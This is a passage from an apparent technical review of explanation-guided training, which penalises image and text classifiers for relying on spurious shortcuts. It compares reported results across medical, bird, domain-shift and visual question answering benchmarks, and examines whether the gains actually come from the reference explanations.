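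They also tried the reverse on data about criminal defendants, training a network that predicts who will reoffend to give *more* weight to race and its interactions with other features. The aim was to reduce the share of people it wrongly flags. For black defendants, this share was 47% with ordinary training, 44% with race hidden and 39% with the extra weight on race. For white defendants, it was 22%, 23% and 20%. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.8%. Other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups, so a network can use race to interpret them. Removing a suspicious-looking feature is therefore not always the right correction.

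### Patches and tags in medical and scientific images

The public ISIC collection of skin photographs already contains a shortcut, because about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers do. Rieger and colleagues tested their networks on images without patches, measuring AUC and the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most cancers and raises few false alarms.

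| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The contextual decomposition penalty improved on ordinary training, but leaving out the images with patches achieved at least half of the same gain. The penalty's remaining advantage was 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1, averaged over three runs.

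On skin images with the same kind of shortcut, none of the six methods in the *Typology* raised accuracy above the 88.4% of ordinary training, and one lowered it to 80.3%. The explanations did improve. With a penalty on Grad-CAM, a score for how much the network focuses on the wrong region fell from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME, a method that perturbs the input and was not part of the training loss. If the test images also contain patches, accuracy is a poor measure of success, because a network that ignores the patches cannot use a feature that helps predict the label.

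A study by Schramowski and colleagues shows a similar drawback. They trained a network to recognise five kinds of object and found that it was using a photographer's source tag in one corner of horse photographs. After they retrained it with a penalty, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

Their main experiment is closer to a real correction because nobody planted the shortcut. They photographed discs of sugar beet leaf, some infected with a fungus, with a camera that records many wavelengths. A network separated healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy. This seemed too high for a difficult task in which about half of the infected samples had no visible spots. The network's heatmaps showed that it was using the agar, the gel under the leaves.

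In explanatory interactive learning, a person marks whatever is irrelevant in the model's explanations, and training continues with that correction. For the leaf images, training penalised Grad-CAM attribution to the background.

| Test images | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Background replaced by the average background colour | 81 | 87 |
| Background replaced by the average colour of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

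The correction lowered accuracy by 4 points on the original images and raised it by 6 or 32 points on the altered ones, depending on how the background was replaced. The results on the altered images show that the network depends less on the agar. But these images are edited versions of the same photographs, so they don't show how well the network would do in another laboratory. With ordinary colour images, the correction lowered accuracy from 89% to 87% and did not fully remove the network's reliance on the background.

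### Tags that survive in deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues found that a gradient penalty can fail in large networks even when the shortcut is simple. They added short text tags to X-rays. For chest X-rays, they used "ABC" for healthy and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and swapped the tags in the test images. For knee X-rays, they gave each of five grades of arthritis its own tag, and assigned tags at random in the test images.

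Their alternative penalises activations, the values in the network's feature maps. A convolutional layer preserves the layout of the image, so they can shrink a mask over the tag to fit each layer and penalise the activations under it. This needs no second derivatives, so in one network it ran almost as fast as ordinary training, while the gradient penalty ran at about a fifth of the speed.

The table shows results with the swapped or random tags. The chest scores are F1 (higher is better), and the knee scores are the average error, measured in grades (lower is better).

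| Training | Chest, DenseNet-121 | Chest, ResNet-18 | Chest, VGG-16 | Knee, DenseNet-121 | Knee, ResNet-18 | Knee, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Tags, no penalty | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| Tags, gradient penalty | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Tags, activation penalty | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

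The gradient penalty worked in two of the six cases. In the knee experiment with VGG-16, it appeared to work only when judged by the input gradients. Just 2% of the tag area was among the strongest quarter of input gradients, but all of it was among the strongest quarter of activations in the deepest layer measured. With the activation penalty, the figures were 7% for the input gradients and 6% for that layer.

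Zhang and colleagues also replaced the exact masks with automatic ones. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of X-rays without tags and masked the pixels it considered unimportant. On chest X-rays, a teacher trained on 1% of the data scored only 0.67, but networks trained with its masks scored between 0.90 and 0.94. On knees, the automatic masks were much less reliable. On the digits, even random masks gave 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the better teacher's masks, so the task was too easy to separate good masks from bad.

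### Guiding networks with boxes

Rao and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of penalties on ordinary photographs. They used VOC and COCO, two image datasets where a network must name every kind of object in a picture. Nobody planted a shortcut in them, but objects have typical surroundings, so a network may treat a person as evidence for a bicycle. The reference explanations were bounding boxes.

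They compared four penalties, different layers of the network and several attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, and the input gradient multiplied by the input. They also tested B-cos networks, whose design provides an exact breakdown of each prediction rather than a post-hoc explanation. For each combination, they tried three penalty strengths and kept every version that no other version beat on all three measures: F1, the pointing game and intersection over union.

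Penalties at the last layer improved the explanations of every type of network. The B-cos networks did best at the level of individual pixels, where one had 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes and an F1 of 79.4%. The best attribution figures for the other networks were 62.3% with integrated gradients and 55.8% for an ordinary network, both with an F1 of about 69%. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the other networks' pixel maps, which may make the maps hard to optimise.

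With boxes for only 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. The Energy loss, which rewards the share of attribution inside the box, also put more attribution on the object itself than the absolute-error penalty did. Rao and colleagues checked this with exact outlines of the objects, which they had not used in training.

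Better focus usually reduced accuracy somewhat. A few guided networks improved on both, with F1 rising by up to 1.4 points, but these were the best of many versions, so part of the gain may be due to selection. As Rao and colleagues explain, larger gains are unlikely because the test photographs have the same typical surroundings as the training photographs, so a network that ignores those surroundings loses useful information.

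Rao and colleagues therefore also used Waterbirds, in which pictures of waterbirds and landbirds are pasted onto water or land backgrounds. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the usual version, where 95% of the birds in the training set have a matching background. Rao and colleagues used a harder version, Waterbirds-100, where the background matches in every training and validation image but in only half of the test images. They provided boxes for 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs. In the reversed task, the network had to name the background, and the penalty discouraged attribution to the bird.

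| Training | Birds: worst group (%) | Birds: overall (%) | Backgrounds: worst group (%) | Backgrounds: overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 80.1 ± 0.2 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 83.6 ± 1.1 |
| Absolute error | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 69.5 ± 0.2 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 82.2 ± 0.9 |

The Energy loss raised accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, by 12.7 points to 56.1%. That is a large gain for so few boxes, and the same boxes could steer the network towards either the bird or the background. But with two classes, 56.1% is only slightly better than chance, so the guided network evidently still relied heavily on the background.

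### Methods that need no explanations

Other methods handle shortcuts with group labels, which give each example's class and shortcut. Waterbirds has four groups, such as waterbirds on land. Group DRO trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) explains, first trains a network normally and then retrains only its last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. The idea is that the network has already learned to recognise the birds and only needs to give that information more weight.

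These methods achieve high accuracy on the usual version of Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% for Group DRO. A reweighting method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reaches 90.9%, or 89.3% without any group labels. It gives birds on mismatched backgrounds average weights of about 6 and 10, compared with 0.3 and 1.9 for birds on matching backgrounds. Loss weighting can therefore work very well against a shortcut without using explanations, provided the training data include examples where the shortcut fails.

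Waterbirds-100 has no training examples in which the bird and background are mismatched. When *Automated Background Swapping* removed the mismatched groups from the training data, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Deep feature reweighting has the same problem if the held-out data contain no waterbirds on land, because it cannot balance a missing group. The 56.1% reported by Rao and colleagues looks better next to that 27.6%, but their network scored 43.4% even without a penalty, so the two set-ups are not directly comparable. An explanation penalty has its clearest advantage when the shortcut never fails in training and somebody knows where it is.

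Group methods can also use explanations in place of group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests ExMap, which groups images by clustering their attribution maps and then retrains the last layer on these groups. ExMap does not use the explanations in the loss.

The most direct comparison comes from *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026), which trains one network to predict the label alongside another that predicts the shortcut, such as the background. A penalty on the similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps pushes the label network to use other parts of the image. The method requires no masks, but it requires a shortcut label for every training image, the same information that Group DRO uses.

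The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs, and the version of eX2L used is the one that compares maps by absolute error. Medina and colleagues created their own split of Waterbirds, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) | eX2L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 63.8 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 | 87.5 ± 0.6 |
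| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 39.6 ± 2.6 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 2.0 |
| Dog breeds, easy backgrounds | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 88.1 ± 1.1 |
| Dog breeds, hard backgrounds | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 54.4 ± 1.4 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |

Most of eX2L's improvement over ordinary training probably comes from how it samples the data. Both eX2L and Group DRO drew equally from every group, while ordinary training did not. In preliminary tests on Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues tried 11 ways of comparing the maps. Worst-group accuracy on the validation set was between 16% and 53% with ordinary sampling, and between 80% and 86% with balanced sampling. They did not report results for ordinary training with balanced sampling, which would show how much the explanations add.

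eX2L does about as well as Group DRO on four of the tests and 12 points better on the hard dog breeds. That gain is promising but uncertain, because results varied widely between runs and the five versions of eX2L in the full test ranged from 38.0% to 66.3%. With a larger network, the advantage over Group DRO on the hard dog breeds shrank to 2.8 points. Training also took about twice as long. Medina and colleagues did not compare eX2L with deep feature reweighting, saying that two-stage training methods are hard to compare fairly with single-stage ones.

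### What a planted shortcut can show

When a shortcut is planted, experimenters can directly measure how much a network relies on it. For example, they can change only the tag on an X-ray and see whether the prediction changes. The experiments with patches and tags are therefore good evidence that a suitable penalty can stop a network from using a feature that someone has located exactly.

Experiments with a known shortcut cannot show that anyone would have found it. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats detection as a separate step that must come before any correction. In the clothing test, Schramowski and colleagues simulated a user who always marks the whole shortcut and nothing else. Their leaf experiment is more informative on this point, because the heatmaps revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted.

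Knowing the shortcut also helps in choosing the penalty's strength. Zhang and colleagues chose it by measuring the loss on validation images with swapped tags. Only someone who knows about the tags would have such images, and they could use the images to retrain the last layer instead.

The size of the gains also depends on the experimenter's choices. The patch in Decoy MNIST identifies the digit perfectly in training and is useless in the test, which makes a gain of 41 points possible. Real shortcuts are often weaker and may still predict the label at another hospital, so removing them should usually bring a smaller gain.

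## Does it help on ordinary data and in new domains?

Most datasets have no planted shortcut, but they have regularities that a model can misuse, such as an object's typical surroundings or one hospital's practices. The VOC and COCO results of Rao and colleagues suggest that correcting explanations should help little where these regularities still hold, and more on images from elsewhere. Most gains in other studies are only a few points, so it matters how much accuracy varies between repeated training runs, which several of these studies don't report.

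### Chest X-rays from the same collection

Faruqui and Dubey tested their Grad-CAM penalties by training 224 networks on VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. The strength of the penalties barely affected median accuracy. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), validation accuracy peaked about one point lower with the penalty than without it. With a stronger penalty, more of each heatmap fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps reached fewer of the boxes, so whether the explanations improved depends on the measure.

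Later in 2026, Faruqui and Dubey (*Learning from the Right Regions*) trained networks to recognise 14 abnormalities at once. Each abnormality has its own heatmap and boxes, so the heatmap for an enlarged heart gets no credit for highlighting a box around a lung problem. The table compares ordinary training with their strongest penalty. F1 pools the decisions on all 14 abnormalities, while average precision measures how well the network ranks the images for each abnormality.

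| Network | Heatmap inside the boxes (%) | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 14.0 → 62.5 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 5.2 → 55.1 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 6.0 → 40.3 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 9.5 → 57.0 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose at least fourfold in every network, while F1 rose slightly in three and fell in one. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, and changing the penalty's strength moved a guided network's F1 by about 0.02 to 0.04, which is as large as the gains in the table. The gains in average precision are larger, but that measure gives rare and common abnormalities equal weight, and the test set has few examples of some rare ones.

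They decided in advance to report results for the strongest penalty and used validation accuracy only to choose which stage of training to keep, so they did not select the penalty strength based on its results. The penalty did not prevent overfitting. The guided networks got all 14 decisions right on 90 to 99% of the training images but only about 74% of the validation images.

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, tested whether human masks are needed. Their model relates the names of four diseases to parts of the X-ray and produces an attention map for each disease. One penalty compares these maps with radiologists' outlines. Another, which needs no annotations, discourages similarity between the maps for different diseases. The table shows the average AUC over five runs.

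| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.881 ± 0.003 |
| Human outlines only | 0.884 ± 0.002 |
| Different maps for different diseases only | 0.893 ± 0.010 |
| Both penalties | 0.893 ± 0.007 |

The gain of 0.012 is larger than the spread between runs, but it comes from the penalty that uses no human reference. Adding the outlines raised F1 from 0.676 to 0.694, with spreads of 0.012 and 0.019, and left AUC unchanged. Shu and colleagues set the weight of both penalties to 1 and kept the version with the best validation AUC. They also report better generalisation, by which they mean a smaller difference between validation and test scores within one collection. They did not test the model on X-rays from another source.

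### Explanations from an earlier model

The reference can also come from a model. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, first train an ordinary classifier and compute its SHAP map for the correct class of each training image. A second network then learns to predict these maps from the images. A new final classifier receives the second network's internal encoding of the map together with the features that the first model extracts. The loss is

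cross-entropy + λ × (squared error of the predicted map)

The table shows accuracy without and with this addition on three sets of small photographs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 67.96 → 70.65 | 36.23 → 39.49 | 52.59 → 55.86 |
| MobileNet | 94.63 → 96.27 | 76.72 → 79.37 | 91.07 → 95.79 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 98.06 → 98.38 | 87.88 → 89.06 | 98.76 → 99.00 |

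Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 0.24 to 4.72 points, and EfficientNet-B2, the most accurate network, gained the least on each dataset. Apicella and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs. They chose λ by trying seven values but do not say which data they used to compare them.

It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the gain. The second network is nearly a full copy of the first, so the guided system is much larger than the one it is compared with. Training the larger system with λ = 0 would separate the effect of size from that of the explanations, but the smallest value tested was 0.2. Unlike an explanation penalty, the loss does not constrain the final classifier's own attributions. Predicting the maps is an extra task that may teach the second network useful features.

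### Small and unbalanced training sets

The theory predicts the largest benefit when labels are scarce. Tao and Shokri tested this with simple drawings in which foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones. The reference highlights the tip of the triangle or part of the curve.

Their method compares internal features instead of attributions. Each training step has two stages:

1. Train the whole network on the label as usual.
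2. Hide everything except the highlighted region and extract the network's features from what is left. Then train one extra layer to make the features of the full image resemble these.

To check that the networks had learned the shape of the head, the researchers tested them on plain triangles and circles. The table shows the average accuracy of 30 networks.

| Training images | Foxes : cats | Labels only (%) | Penalty of Ross and colleagues (%) | Tao and Shokri (%) |
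|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1:1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 100 | 1:1 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| 500 | 1:1 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 1:1 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |
| 50 | 1:9 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| 100 | 1:9 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 65.7 |
| 500 | 1:9 | 73.1 | 70.7 | 81.1 |
| 1,000 | 1:9 | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.5 |

With equal numbers of foxes and cats, the gain from explanations shrank from 18.5 points with 50 images to 7 points with 1,000. With nine cats for every fox, it disappeared by 1,000 images. With 100 images at that ratio, explanation masks for only the ten foxes raised accuracy from 57.3% to 64.2%.

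Guidance also made the networks' predictions more alike. Ten networks trained on the same 50 images with labels alone agreed on 56.0% of their test predictions, barely more than chance, while ten guided networks agreed on 92.7%. On the ordinary fox and cat test images, the guided networks' accuracy had a spread of 2.9 points between runs, so a difference of 18.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Tao and Shokri tried nine combinations of learning rates for their own method but list only one rate for ordinary training. They don't say which data they used to choose between the combinations.

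Masks also cost money. By their figures, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. Their method needed between a third and a tenth as many images to reach the same accuracy. If it needs a third as many, labelling more images would be cheaper, unless images are hard to get, as with a rare disease.

The drawings are an unusually favourable case, because one small region contains everything needed for the right answer. The only real images were photographs of two nearly identical bird species that differ in beak size. Guidance improved accuracy on these too, and agreement between networks rose from 58.4% to 87.0% with 60 training images.

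### Photographs from another collection

VLCS is a standard test of whether an image classifier works in a new domain. It combines four collections of photographs (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09) that share five classes. A network learns from one collection, then classifies images from another without retraining. The collections differ in how people chose and framed the pictures. Caltech101, for example, mostly shows single objects in the centre of the image.

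Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, use VLCS to test ALIGN, a method that learns its own reference masks. A small second network, the masker, highlights part of each image. The classifier then sees the highlighted part and the remainder separately, and the masker tries to increase the difference

(probability of the correct class from the highlighted part) − (the same probability from the remainder)

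Suppose a classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 from the part of the image the masker highlights and 0.2 from the rest, a difference of 0.7. The masker's loss is the squared gap between that difference and 1, or 0.09, plus terms that keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the masker and the classifier, and the classifier's loss includes a penalty for the mismatch between its Grad-CAM heatmap and the current mask.

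EGAT, a method by Chen and colleagues, combines an explanation penalty with adversarial training. For each training image, it searches for the tiny change that most increases the loss, then penalises the network if this change alters its prediction or its heatmap. The table shows the accuracy of both methods on all 12 pairs of collections. DRE is an earlier method that encourages consistent heatmaps when two images are blended. Hong and colleagues list identical results for DRE and for ALIGN without its mask penalty, so comparing DRE with the full ALIGN method shows the effect of the masks.

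| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary, ResNet-18 (%) | DRE, ResNet-18 (%) | ALIGN, ResNet-18 (%) | Ordinary, ResNet-50 (%) | EGAT, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | LabelMe | 59.43 | 51.71 | 56.89 | 52.64 | 64.62 |
| VOC2007 | Caltech101 | 98.31 | 99.52 | 99.53 | 94.34 | 97.87 |
| VOC2007 | SUN09 | 73.02 | 73.74 | 74.03 | 71.49 | 74.66 |
| LabelMe | VOC2007 | 67.27 | 58.53 | 73.63 | 66.55 | 69.77 |
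| LabelMe | Caltech101 | 90.04 | 89.59 | 96.63 | 91.59 | 94.34 |
| LabelMe | SUN09 | 56.36 | 51.35 | 61.36 | 56.40 | 57.33 |
| Caltech101 | VOC2007 | 51.68 | 53.11 | 49.60 | 48.01 | 46.59 |
| Caltech101 | LabelMe | 38.89 | 41.64 | 42.24 | 28.11 | 38.15 |
| Caltech101 | SUN09 | 42.03 | 43.87 | 48.04 | 34.66 | 39.04 |
| SUN09 | VOC2007 | 64.65 | 66.76 | 61.01 | 63.14 | 66.22 |
| SUN09 | LabelMe | 59.66 | 57.78 | 62.07 | 57.54 | 67.68 |
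| SUN09 | Caltech101 | 73.37 | 83.24 | 65.77 | 73.45 | 74.20 |
| Average | | 64.6 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 61.5 | 65.9 |

Hong and colleagues highlight ALIGN's largest lead over the best alternative, 96.63% accuracy against 91.92%, for networks trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101. ALIGN had the highest accuracy on 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test collections but did worse than ordinary training on the other four. On average, it gained 1.3 points over ordinary training and 1.7 over DRE, but results for single pairs ranged from 15 points above DRE to 17 points below it. The runs were not repeated, so it is unclear how much of this variation is chance. It is also unclear whether the cross-validation that set the loss weights used only the training collection.

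The results are weaker on Terra Incognita, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. ALIGN had the best accuracy for only 1 of the 12 pairs of locations. Its average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training and 32.7% for DRE. The gain over ordinary training depends on one pair, where accuracy rose from 18.75% to 43.01%. On the other 11 pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. ALIGN did better on AUC, where it had the best score for six pairs.

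EGAT beat ordinary training on 11 of the 12 VLCS pairs, by 4.4 points on average. Part of this gain may be due to a weak baseline. The baseline ResNet-50 in the EGAT experiments did 3 points worse on average than the smaller baseline ResNet-18 in the ALIGN experiments, and EGAT's average is the same as ALIGN's. For networks trained on Caltech101 and tested on LabelMe, the two baselines differ by more than 10 points, so the set-up can affect results as much as the method does.

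Chen and colleagues also tested a method that penalises large input gradients everywhere, without any reference. It averaged 63.6%, a gain about half as large as EGAT's. They removed EGAT's explanation penalty only in tests on familiar data, so they don't show how much it contributes in new domains. They kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy and report no repeated runs. They give EGAT the best average rank among six methods, 2.17, but this is unreliable because, for two of the other methods, three figures each appear twice with the training and test collections swapped, which looks like a copying error.

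### How good does the reference have to be?

Chen and colleagues tried making EGAT's greyscale reference worse, by adding random noise, and replacing it with masks made by people. The table shows the results for networks trained on Caltech101. (Their caption names VOC2007 as the training set, but the figures match the Caltech101 networks.)

| Reference | LabelMe (%) | SUN09 (%) | VOC2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
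| None (ordinary training) | 28.11 | 34.66 | 48.01 |
| Greyscale with heavy noise | 36.86 | 37.42 | 40.96 |
| Greyscale with slight noise | 38.02 | 38.58 | 46.55 |
| Greyscale | 38.15 | 39.04 | 46.59 |
| Human masks | 40.19 | 45.44 | 56.80 |

On VOC2007, whether EGAT helps depends on the quality of the reference. Human masks raised accuracy from 46.59% to 56.80%, well above ordinary training, while the noisy reference lowered it to 7 points below ordinary training. On LabelMe, EGAT beat ordinary training by almost 9 points even with the noisy reference, so most of the gain there must come from something other than the reference's content, perhaps the adversarial training.

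On LabelMe and SUN09, changing the guided attribution method from Grad-CAM to SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, worked about as well as using human masks with Grad-CAM. With the greyscale reference, SmoothGrad gave 40.51% on LabelMe and 44.50% on SUN09. On VOC2007, it gave 50.20%, far below the result with human masks.

A poor reference can also do harm. Hong and colleagues replaced ALIGN's learned masks with those from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program that outlines objects whether or not they matter for the task, so in a picture of dogs it may outline the furniture. On familiar data, these masks lowered accuracy on all four VLCS collections by 0.1 to 2.7 points compared with using no masks. These figures contradict the paper's statement that outside masks helped.

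In another test, they blurred everything outside the mask and gave the image to an ordinary network. On VOC2007, the network scored 80.00% with the general-purpose masks, 85.92% with ALIGN's masks and 85.35% on the unaltered images. The general-purpose masks evidently excluded useful parts of the picture.

ALIGN's masks have a different weakness. The masker learns what to highlight from the classifier's predictions, so if the classifier recognises birds by the branches they sit on, highlighting the branches lowers the masker's loss. A human mask can show that the branches are irrelevant, but the masker has no independent source for that information. The preference for small masks may remove some of the background, but it could just as well remove part of the bird. This weakness may be one reason ALIGN's gains are so uneven.

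### Fakes of an unfamiliar kind

Detecting fake images is another good test, because new ways to make fakes keep appearing. In human-salience training, the reference is a map of the regions that people marked or looked at while judging an image. The usual penalty compares this map with the network's class activation map for the correct class.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, argue that this overlooks the other class. Suppose a face detector's score for "real" gets 3 points from the hair and 1 from the eyes, while its score for "fake" gets 3 from the hair and 0 from the eyes. The map for "real" highlights the hair, but the hair contributes equally to both scores, so the eyes decide the answer. They tested three ways to use both maps:

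- The difference version compares the human map with the difference between the two maps.
- The per-class version compares the correct class's map with the human map, and the wrong class's map with its inverse.
- The contrast version also compares the correct class's map with the human map, but makes the wrong class's map the inverse of the correct class's map.

The table shows AUC over ten runs.

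| Test | Usual human-guided penalty | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | 0.602 ± 0.029 | 0.651 ± 0.041 | 0.651 ± 0.023 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |
| Fake irises | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.790 ± 0.089 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |

The baseline already uses human maps, so these results compare one kind of guidance with another and don't show whether guidance is better than none. Every term in the loss had the same weight, which leaves little room to select favourable settings.

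The gain of 0.049 on faces is larger than the spread for most versions, but it does not extend to every kind of fake. The training set included fakes from StyleGAN2, an image generator. With the difference version, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on fakes from StyleGAN2 and three closely related generators. It fell from 0.576 to 0.555 on ProGAN, and on StarGAN it fell from 0.376, which was already worse than guessing, to 0.348. The penalty therefore seems to have helped the network recognise fakes related to those in its training set, but not fakes in general.

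Each iris test used a kind of fake that was missing from training, such as printed photographs or patterned contact lenses. The contrast version was better on all seven kinds, but only by 0.001 to 0.006, far less than the spread between runs. The X-ray test used images from the same source as training, and all three versions lowered AUC by about 0.01, which is small but about twice the baseline's spread.

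### Highlighted words and new kinds of text

The claim that training on highlighted words helps a model with new kinds of text comes from Stacey and colleagues (2022) and *ER-Test* (Joshi and colleagues, 2022). Most earlier studies had tested models on the same dataset they were trained on. According to *ER-Test*, the few out-of-distribution tests, including the one by Stacey and colleagues, were small and covered only a narrow range of changes from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues later re-examined the claim.

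Joshi and colleagues therefore proposed three kinds of test. For a model that learned from film reviews, they could look like this:

- **An unseen dataset:** the model judges restaurant reviews instead.
- **A contrast set:** someone makes a small edit that changes the correct label, such as replacing "gripping" with "tedious".
- **A functional test:** simple sentences check one ability at a time, such as understanding "not good".

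A model that looks only for words like "excellent" may do well on restaurant reviews but misread "not excellent". Good results on another dataset therefore don't prove that training on highlighted words has taught the model to read the whole sentence.

Large language models can also provide explanations for training. Hong and colleagues mention studies in which a small model learns from reasons written by a large one. Unlike an explanation penalty, this method uses written reasons rather than attributions, and the training need not compare them with what the small model's prediction depends on. Tao and Shokri suggest a closer equivalent that would highlight the important words in a prompt and train a small extra layer at each attention block to bring out their features. They leave this for future work, and Chen and colleagues likewise leave vision-language models for future work.

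## Do the gains come from the reference explanations?

A guided model may beat an unguided one for reasons unrelated to the content of the reference. An explanation penalty adds a second objective to training, so the model fits the labels more slowly and often becomes less sensitive to its inputs. Both changes can improve accuracy on new data even if the reference points to the wrong features. Some earlier results suggest this. Shu and colleagues found a gain in AUC using a penalty without a human reference, and EGAT still helped on LabelMe when its reference was very noisy.

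A random-reference control can separate the effect of the references' content from the effect of the penalty itself. Researchers train the model again with the same data, penalty and settings, but replace every reference with a random one, such as a box of the same size in a random place. Suppose accuracy is 70% without guidance, 74% with random references and 75% with real ones. Real references then give a 5-point gain over the unguided model, but only 1 point of that gain depends on what the references contain.

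Comparing against random references can also overstate the benefit of real ones. A random reference may steer the model away from useful features, and the measured difference then includes that harm.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. The model can often guess the answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises such guessing by making different answers common in the training and test data. For example, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in the training data but less frequent in the test data.

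*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points, supposedly by making models rely on the right regions of the image. Both methods use input gradients to measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to each region.

- HINT, which the *Typology* also tested, penalises the model if it ranks the regions differently from people.
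- Self-critical reasoning (SCR) penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. In a second stage, it also penalises the model if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the same baseline model separately with real references, reversed references that marked the unimportant regions as important, and random references. The random references either stayed fixed or changed on every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on VQA-CPv2 and VQAv2. In VQAv2, the common answers are the same in training and testing.

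| Reference | HINT, VQA-CPv2 (%) | SCR, VQA-CPv2 (%) | HINT, VQAv2 (%) | SCR, VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, the whole gain remained when the references were wrong. The differences between real, reversed and random references were not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.3). On VQAv2, every version did worse than the baseline.

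Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions. Accuracy on these rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and real references, and to 66.9% with fixed random ones. Accuracy on number questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, stayed between 11% and 14%. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the baseline had learned to answer "no", and that anything that weakens this tendency helps when "yes" becomes more common.

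To test this, they replaced the explanation penalty with a much simpler second loss term, in which the target score for every possible answer is zero. This lowers all the scores, whether the model is right or wrong, and needs no annotations. When applied to 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2, about the same as HINT and SCR. It also reduced accuracy on VQAv2 less than those methods did, to 62.6%.

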